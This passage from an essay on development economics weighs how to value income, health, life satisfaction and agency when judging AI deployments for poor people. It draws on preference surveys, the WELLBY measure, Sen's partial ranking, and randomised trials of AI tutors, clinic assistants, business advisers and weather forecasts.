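The figure of 318 is the least reliable of the four. About 38 percent of respondents always chose to save the extra child, even when the alternative was $10 million in grants. Their answers set no upper limit on the value of a life, so the average depends heavily on how statisticians treat them. Even with the statisticians' chosen method, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 178 grants per child. Some of these respondents said that life is sacred and cannot be compared with money. Others doubted that the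 cash would reach people or that families would use it well, so their choices are weak evidence of how much they value income.

A different weakness of the first method is that it requires people to understand small risks. Only about a third of respondents correctly said that a 1 in 100 risk is larger than a 2 in 1,000 risk, which is worse than guessing. Redfern and colleagues left out people who failed basic checks, but the remaining answers were still not proportional to the risk. In an earlier pilot, making a vaccine thirty times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. If the main survey had asked about a reduction that large, the implied value of a life could have been a fifteenth as large.

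People may also have said what they thought sounded decent. In practice, poor families often spend little on preventive health care, which suggests that they place a much lower value on health, though they may not know how well such care works.

IDinsight tried to fix these problems in 2025 with smaller pilots in Kenya and India. It gave people more time to think, checked their understanding more carefully and experimented with rewarding honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent. The Kenyan results were close to those of 2019, and about a quarter of respondents there still refused any amount of cash in place of a child's life. Similar answers six years apart suggest that people were not answering at random, but people could also have misunderstood the questions in the same way both times.

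The survey is good evidence that many poor people care more about survival, especially children's survival, than outsiders had assumed, but it is weak evidence for any exact rate. GiveWell seems to have read it this way, since it moved its weights towards the respondents' answers without adopting them.

### Life satisfaction as a common unit

Another approach is to measure how much each deployment improves people's satisfaction with their lives, so that nobody has to decide how much income a health gain is worth. The unit is the well-being-adjusted life year (WELLBY), which the Happier Lives Institute, a British research organisation, explains in *The WELLBY*. One WELLBY is a one-point rise, on a scale from 0 to 10, in one person's life satisfaction for one year. If a chatbot raises a woman's satisfaction from 5 to 5.5 for two years, she gains one WELLBY.

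The WELLBY is appealing because it is based on people's own judgement of their lives, and it can capture benefits that income and health statistics miss, such as company or relief from anxiety. It can also change which programmes look best. The Happier Lives Institute's *Living review of WELLBY cost-effectiveness analyses* estimates that GiveDirectly's cash grants produce a WELLBY for about $132, and that group therapy from the charity StrongMinds produces one for about $25. A funder could compare an AI crop adviser with a mental health chatbot in the same way.

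Saving lives is harder to include, and the review leaves out programmes that mainly aim to do so. *Estimating moral weights* (2020), an earlier paper from the Happier Lives Institute, used WELLBYs to compare preventing a young child's death with doubling someone's consumption. Any such comparison needs a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which living is no better for a person than not living.

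Suppose the five children saved by the clinic tool would rate their lives at 4 out of 10, and that doubling someone's consumption raises their satisfaction by 0.2 points, an estimate from rich countries. The crop adviser then produces 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 WELLBYs. If the neutral point is 0, the clinic tool produces 300 × 4 = 1,200. If it is 3.5, the tool produces only 300 × 0.5 = 150, less than the crop adviser. Choosing the neutral point is as much a moral judgement as choosing GiveWell's weights, but readers are less likely to notice it.

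Sen's objection to judging lives by satisfaction, that people adapt to their circumstances, also applies to WELLBYs. If a man who goes blind from diabetes is as satisfied after two years as he was before, an AI screening tool that saved his sight would get credit for only two years of benefit.

How much people adapt depends on what happens to them. Clark, d'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany and found little sign that those who fell into poverty got used to it. This is good evidence against the view that satisfaction always recovers, but it is less useful for understanding people who have been poor all their lives, since most Germans who become poor remember being better off.

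Galbraith and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, surveyed communities with little money, many of whose members identify as Indigenous. According to the magazine Big Think, average satisfaction across 19 of these communities was 6.8 out of 10, although most had money incomes below $1,000 a person. People there may have adapted to having little, or they may have land, food and company that aren't counted in money incomes. We can't tell which from satisfaction scores alone.

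### Sen's partial ranking

Sen thought that evaluators often don't need exact weights. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), he recommended ranking one option above another only if it is better under every reasonable weighting, and otherwise leaving the two unranked.

Suppose the funder has a third option, a nutrition chatbot that would double consumption for 500 people for a year and save 50 healthy years. Suppose also that reasonable people value a healthy year at between 1 and 6 doublings, a range that covers most of the rates above.

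| Option | Doublings | Healthy years | Total if a healthy year is worth 1 | Total if it is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop adviser | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clinic tool | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Nutrition chatbot | 500 | 50 | 550 | 800 |

The crop adviser beats the nutrition chatbot at every rate in the range, even though the chatbot saves more healthy years. The funder can therefore reject the chatbot without settling on a rate. But the clinic tool beats the crop adviser only if a healthy year is worth more than 3.3 doublings, so the funder still can't rank those two.

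Some real choices are easier than this because people who disagree widely about the value of a life can still agree on them. In *Apples, Oranges, and Outcomes*, GiveWell very roughly estimates that $10,000 could either double consumption for about 15 very poor people for a year or prevent two children from dying of malaria. Cash is the better choice only if a child's life is worth less than 7.5 doublings, and even GiveWell's rate for income programmes is about 50 doublings. The estimate leaves out the benefits of cash to neighbours, but malaria medicine would still be the better choice if those benefits made cash four times as valuable.

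A funder that can't rank two options still has to spend the money. It could collect more evidence to narrow the range, or split the budget. If each deployment gives half the benefit for half the money, splitting gives 500 doublings and 150 healthy years. But someone who is sure that a healthy year is worth 5 doublings will think half the money went to the worse option.

The ranking also depends on which weightings count as reasonable. If the funder includes the weightings of people who would never accept cash in place of a life, the rate has no upper limit. The nutrition chatbot beats the crop adviser at rates above 10 doublings per healthy year, so the funder could no longer reject the chatbot in favour of the adviser. Adding agency as a third objective could also undo the ranking, for example if the crop adviser left farmers dependent on one company. Sen's method reduces the number of judgements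 needed but doesn't eliminate them.

### Who should set the weights?

**Experts** know how illnesses affect people's lives, and they can spot contradictions like the ministry's. But knowing how many people a clinic tool will save isn't enough to decide how much a life matters compared with a better diet. Experts can also be wrong about what other people value, as the economists' low predictions for Ghana and Kenya suggest.

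Funders have to decide how to spend their own money, and someone who gives to a charity is entitled to ask what it values. GiveWell has a spreadsheet in which donors can enter their own weights. The main problem with letting funders set the weights is that they don't live with the results. GiveWell's staff had valued an adult's life well above a child's, partly because adults earn money and care for others, but people in Ghana and Kenya valued a child's life more. GiveWell also admits that the donors who helped set the weights for different ages were not very diverse.

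Elected governments have a better claim to decide for a whole country, because voters can remove them. They also have to weigh an AI service against roads, salaries and everything else in the budget. In a comment on GiveWell's article, Mark Laichena, who has worked on cash and health programmes, suggests looking at what politicians spend money and campaign on. He says that after families used GiveDirectly's grants to replace their grass roofs, the local member of parliament started a programme to do the same for others. But budgets can reflect corruption, or a preference for projects that voters can see before the next election. And many of the world's poorest people live under governments they cannot vote out, or belong to minorities that are usually outvoted.

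The people affected know best what an extra meal or a working clinic would mean to them. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* argues that asking them moves power away from distant staff. GiveWell pays for IDinsight's surveys, so IDinsight has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound. It is hard to find out what people want, though, when their answers depend on the wording of the question or when they have learned to expect little.

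Some researchers would involve people in designing an AI project from the start. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the communities an AI system affects should decide what counts as "social good", using capabilities as a guide. Its example is contact-tracing apps, which can protect public health but threaten privacy. How much each matters depends on which freedoms people value most, and the loss of privacy may be worse for some groups than for others. The paper rejects adding up everyone's benefits because a large total can hide serious harm to a minority.

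Asking people to weigh the objectives themselves works best when a project affects one community and its members broadly agree. Bondi and colleagues recognise that someone has to reconcile different views, which participation alone does not do. If the men in a village want a crop adviser and the women want a midwife with a diagnostic tool, a meeting may only show who has more power. Separate meetings for women would help. So would letting people discuss the options before they answer, as IDinsight now recommends.

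A village meeting also cannot decide between its own village's needs and another's. A funder choosing between them needs a rate for trading one objective against another that applies to both villages. The funder could ask people in both places what they value, publish the range of answers, and show whether its decision would change within that range. If it would, an elected government has a better claim than a foreign charity to make the final choice, provided the people who stand to lose can vote and be heard.

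## The same deployments judged by each objective

A funder can trade one objective for another only if it knows how a deployment affects both. The table shows how five deployments did on each objective. "Unchanged" means researchers found no change they could distinguish from chance, so there may still have been a small one. "Not measured" means the objective was not among a trial's main outcomes.

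| Deployment | Income | Consumption of the poorest | Health or learning | MPI | Agency or dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business adviser (Kenya) | Unchanged on average, worsened for weaker businesses | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Clinic assistant (Nairobi) | Not measured | Not measured | Unchanged | Not measured | Not measured |
| School tutor (Edo State, and Türkiye for dependence) | Not measured | Not measured | Improved | Unchanged | Worsened by a chatbot that gave answers, unchanged by one that gave hints |
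| Monsoon forecast (Telangana) | Unchanged | Unchanged | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Phone-data targeting of aid (Bangladesh) | Not measured | Worsened compared with house visits, improved compared with a random draw | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

Some of these marks are partly inferences. Nobody calculated the MPI for the pupils in Edo State, but the programme could hardly have changed it. The Telangana trial measured the consumption of all its farmers, not only the poorest. In Bangladesh, researchers counted how many poor households each method would find, but didn't measure what those households went on to consume. The Bangladesh mark also assumes the same number of grants under each method, but phone records can do better than visits when the budget is small.

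Seventeen of the 25 cells are marked "not measured", and only one shows a clear improvement. The researchers had no reason to calculate an MPI for clinic patients, but someone who cites one of these trials as proof that AI benefits poor people is relying on one or two cells in its row.

### Where the verdict reverses

An adviser like the one in Kenya could raise average profit while weaker businesses lose money. Tutoring can show a milder version of this pattern. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use Google's AI model, Gemini, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and teachers planned and led the lessons. An outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

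Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Pupils who started ahead gained more. For each standard deviation by which a pupil's first score was higher, the effect grew by 0.195. If 0.26 is the effect for an average pupil and the relationship is a straight line, then

effect = 0.26 + 0.195 × starting score,

where the starting score is in standard deviations from the average. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, a pupil one below gained about 0.06, and roughly the weakest tenth gained nothing. A ministry that wants to raise the average would expand the programme. One that wants every child to master basic arithmetic might first look for something that helps the pupils furthest behind.

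These pupils were in grades 7 and 8, so many were young enough to count towards the MPI's attendance indicator. Google says fewer than two-thirds of pupils in Sierra Leone finish junior secondary school, and teachers reported that pupils rushed to the Gemini lessons. If the lessons kept some pupils from dropping out, the MPI could fall, but higher scores alone would not change it.

A tool can also help people while they have it but leave them less able without it, as the ordinary chatbot did in Türkiye. It was a success judged by practice scores but a failure judged by the exam.

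Time savings can look better by agency than by income. In a survey for the Cherie Blair Foundation's *Adopted, not embedded* (2026), 69 percent of women entrepreneurs said AI saves them time. The foundation warns that they may spend that time caring for relatives, in which case their businesses would not grow. A finance ministry would then see no benefit, but a woman who had wanted more time with her mother might see a large one. Another woman might have had no say in how she spent the extra time.

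Using an algorithm to decide who gets aid can look worse when judged by agency than by accuracy. The World Bank describes a 67-year-old widow who lost her subsidised grain because a government's AI system wrongly matched her late husband, a street vendor, to a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later found thousands of similar cases. Even if such a system made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced, it could leave people like her with less control if they could argue with an official before but have nobody to argue with now.

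### How the objective changes the design

A crop adviser judged by this season's harvest should simply answer questions, but a tutor judged by learning should usually withhold the answer. In Sierra Leone, Gemini asked pupils guiding questions in 76 percent of its messages and gave a solution outright in only 2 percent. Pupils mainly sought direct answers in 5 percent of conversations. But they had a teacher in the room, and a pupil alone at home before a test may well be less patient with guiding questions.

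An AI assistant in a clinic has to help today's patient get the right treatment and also help staff stay able to treat patients without it when the power fails. AI Consult's design is a reasonable compromise because it comments on what the clinical officer has already typed.

The objective also determines which phones a service should work on. Recruiting on Facebook and advising through WhatsApp, as in the Kenyan trial, is a cheap way to reach young graduates with smartphones, and it may be enough if the aim is to raise average income. But according to the World Bank, many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, so a service for the poorest will often have to work by voice call. A developer who counts only users per dollar has little reason to build a voice service.

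J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a pilot in Pakistan of a service for people who cannot read. The pilot will randomly assign 200 people to business advice, emotional support, both or neither. It will measure profits, decisions and psychological well-being, which covers more of the table than most trials do. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of a difference is √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations, so the pilot can detect only very large effects. J-PAL presents it as preparation for a bigger trial.

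Helping the weakest users may require a different product. The researchers in the Kenyan study think weaker owners followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. A version for these owners might make one cautious suggestion at a time instead of several.

Ordinary product testing could easily lead a developer to reject that version. Suppose one adviser raises the profits of stronger businesses by 15 percent and lowers those of weaker ones by 10 percent, while a more cautious adviser raises everyone's by 2 percent. If half the businesses are weaker, the average change with the first adviser is 2.5 percent, so a developer who picks the higher average will keep the adviser that harms weaker businesses. Google similarly expects that better accuracy or explanations won't be enough to help pupils who start behind,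 and suspects that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers are the main barriers.

Who can run the system matters mostly for agency. NeuralGCM, one of the models behind India's 2025 monsoon forecasts, can run on a laptop, according to Digital Watch's *AI forecasts help millions of Indian farmers*. A national weather office could therefore produce its own forecasts, although it would still need current weather data and staff who can tell when the model is wrong. *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* reports that the researchers behind those forecasts are training meteorologists and have started with Bangladesh, Chile, Ethiopia, Kenya and Nigeria. AI Consult ran on a closed OpenAI model that no clinic could host. A health ministry that cared only about this year's patients would choose the most accurate model, whoever owned it, but one that also feared dependence might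 accept a slightly less accurate model that it could run itself.

*Next-Billion AI Index* (Rawat, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading AI systems on ten such properties, including affordability, whether they work on poor infrastructure, and how well they fit local needs. The idea was tried out in interviews with eleven founders, developers and other practitioners, but not with the people who would use the systems. Rawat, He and colleagues say that the index covers only preconditions for usefulness, and that establishing whether a system is useful requires evaluation with local people. A voice service in the right language that runs on a cheap phone would score well and could still give bad business advice.

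### Why evidence favours some objectives

Software records each use within seconds. The clinic trial in Nairobi counted treatment failures after 14 days, and the Sierra Leone trial tested pupils after about two months. Other objectives take far longer to measure. A 13-year-old in Sierra Leone will not earn an adult wage until the 2030s, and it may take years to tell whether a health worker who uses an AI assistant has lost the ability to work without it. Survival is also slow to measure, because deaths are so rare in primary care that a trial needs a very large number of patients.

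Evidence about test scores therefore accumulates faster than evidence about income or independence, regardless of which matters more. *AI RCTs Are Booming*, an August 2026 Center for Global Development note by Ohlenburg, Hanney and colleagues, counts the trials that economists have registered. Nearly one in five of the trials registered in 2026 involve AI, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. The share is lower in poor countries but is rising just as steeply. Behaviour, education and labour account for more than half of the AI trials.

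Project AI Evidence, which J-PAL launched in 2025, shows a similar mixture. J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good* reports that the first funding round supported four randomized trials and four pilots in seven countries. In Tamil Nadu, health workers will use a handheld heart monitor and a machine-learning model to find people at risk of silent heart attacks, and researchers will measure diagnoses and whether patients follow them up. A Ugandan project will study whether an app that assesses photographs of coffee beans improves farmers' decisions and incomes. MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations* describes other projects on pupils' learning in India and Kenya and on whether an AI tool helps Kenyan jobseekers find work.

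These projects could fill several empty cells in the table, above all for income. None of their descriptions mentions the consumption of the poorest or whether people can manage without the tool. Because Google's charitable arm and Amazon's cloud business are among the project's backers, it is especially useful that J-PAL says it wants to scale down harmful tools as well as expand good ones.

Growth is even harder to study with trials. Moss's *More evidence won't save development* lists questions that trials cannot answer, including how to make poor countries rich and how to use demand for data centres to create economic opportunities. 3ie's *The wrong fight* summarises the economist Dean Karlan's reply that trials make up only a quarter of published work and that a funder should want some information before it spends money. Both are right, but about different decisions, since a trial can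 help a ministry decide whether to buy an AI tutor but can't show whether it should have built a power station instead. In *There is no randomising a technological revolution*, Hanney, who co-wrote the Center for Global Development's note, expects trials to produce many useful but very specific findings about tools that are already out of date.

### Testing a technology that keeps changing

The Center for Global Development found that the average AI trial is planned to last 11.3 months, during which the leading companies release more than three generations of models. Publication adds to the delay. The trial of the Kenyan adviser ran from May to November 2023, and the researchers were still presenting the results to managers in April 2026. Agweyu and colleagues call their findings a "temporal benchmark" because newer models will probably perform better than the one they tested.

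Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the trial, which gives a clear result, but people may no longer use that model afterwards. They can also let the model change, as in Sierra Leone, where pupils had Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google argues that this is how real classrooms use AI. The result is more realistic but does not show how much each model contributed. The World Bank suggests measuring the model's performance throughout a trial and checking how it relates to the effect on people. If better answers did not bring better results in the trial, researchers have less reason to expect much from the next model.

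Comparison groups are changing too. In 2023, 80 percent of the Kenyan business owners had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In a trial today, many people in the comparison group may use a free chatbot of their own. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations, everyone in one group uses it, and 40 percent of the other group find something equally good for themselves. The trial will then report

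0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18.

That is the right answer for a ministry deciding whether to supply the tutor, because some pupils would have had similar help anyway. But it understates the effect of AI on a pupil who would otherwise have no such help, and the poorest pupils are the least likely to have found a chatbot on their own.

Even an unchanged tool can do well in one place or year and badly in another. The Telangana trial covered a single monsoon, for which the forecast was right. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* says the method would have been right about 73 percent of the time over the past fifty years. An Indian plant scientist quoted in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* warns that if a forecast wrongly promises early rain, seedlings can die and farmers must pay to sow again. If the gain from each correct forecast and the loss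 from each wrong one are fixed, farmers come out ahead on average only if the loss is less than 0.73 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.7 times the gain. A trial in a year when the forecast was right can't show whether the loss is that small. Other forecasts may go unused. The Innovation Commission cites a trial in Maharashtra in which text messages about weather and markets did not change what farmers did.

The Center for Global Development suspects that the skill of the team running an AI service may matter more than which service it is. If so, a good result from a well-funded pilot is weak evidence of what a busy district office would achieve. AI trials are also less likely than other trials to involve a government (10.7 percent compared with 14.1 percent), although governments are usually the ones that can expand a service nationwide.

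The note proposes adding a third group to trials, which would receive the version a government could afford. That version might use a cheaper model, work on most phones, or rely on ordinary officials instead of the researchers' staff. This group would be especially useful for judging effects on the poorest people, who are likely to get that version. The note also recommends that researchers publish results before their papers are ready and register pilots that failed. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, recommend standard sets of tasks and clear records of versions, which would make it easier to compare a trial of one model with a trial of its successor.

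### Early indicators as substitutes

If income and survival take years to measure, evaluators could rely on things that change sooner, such as use, accuracy or the quality of clinical notes. The World Bank gives these indicators a large role in its evaluation guidance. It advises governments to decide in advance how accurate a model must be, check it on local data, and recheck it regularly because accuracy can decline as circumstances change. Once the system is in use, its operators should track how often users override its advice and how often it breaks down. They can also run short experiments that compare two versions.

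This is good advice for improving a service. The results arrive while the model is still in use, and they can reveal that a service has no chance of working, as when a forecast never reaches farmers' phones. A small charity may also be unable to afford a trial, since AI has made services much cheaper to build but hasn't reduced the cost of trials as much.

The World Bank still wants an impact evaluation before a government expands a service, and wants the evaluation to cover people who don't use the service. For instance, clinics with AI might draw the best staff away from clinics without it. In a trial that compared only the patients of the two kinds of clinic, the harm to patients at clinics without AI would look like a benefit to patients at clinics with it.

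Early indicators mislead most when a tool changes what they measure. Pupils who do well in practice usually do well in exams because both depend on understanding the material. Suppose that, without AI, 10 extra points in practice go with 6 extra points in the exam. The ordinary chatbot in Türkiye raised practice scores by 14 points, so an evaluator would have forecast an exam gain of about 8 points. Instead, exam scores fell by 5 points. Practice scores no longer predicted exam scores because pupils could now get the practice problems right without understanding them. Clinical notes may have a similar problem.

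Dasgupta (2026) reports in *J-PAL: Measure impact, not engagement with AI rollout* that Iqbal Dhaliwal, J-PAL's global director, has warned governments that "dashboard success" can become "welfare failure". Some substitutes for measuring welfare directly are still usable. If a trial had shown that a forecast raises farmers' consumption, a ministry switching from text messages to voice calls could fairly safely judge the change by how many farmers receive and understand the forecast. Practice scores would be an unsafe guide for a school switching to a chatbot that gives more answers, because the extra answers change how pupils earn those scores.

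IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a workable order in which developers first make sure that the product functions, then run an impact evaluation. They then improve the product through short experiments, using early indicators where necessary, and run another full evaluation once the product, its users or their circumstances have changed enough. This seems better than delaying the impact evaluation until the product is mature, because the first evaluation shows which early indicators are reliable. IDinsight leaves "enough" to judgement. A new trial is probably needed if a new model starts making decisions for users, but probably not if it only gives the same kind of advice slightly more accurately.

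Researchers can also keep their lists of who won and lost the draw and return to both groups years later. In Edo State, where pupils used a chatbot in 2024, a follow-up could show whether the winners stayed in school longer or earned more than the pupils who lost the draw. It could therefore show how well gains in test scores predict higher income, which would be useful to know even though the chatbot itself is already obsolete.
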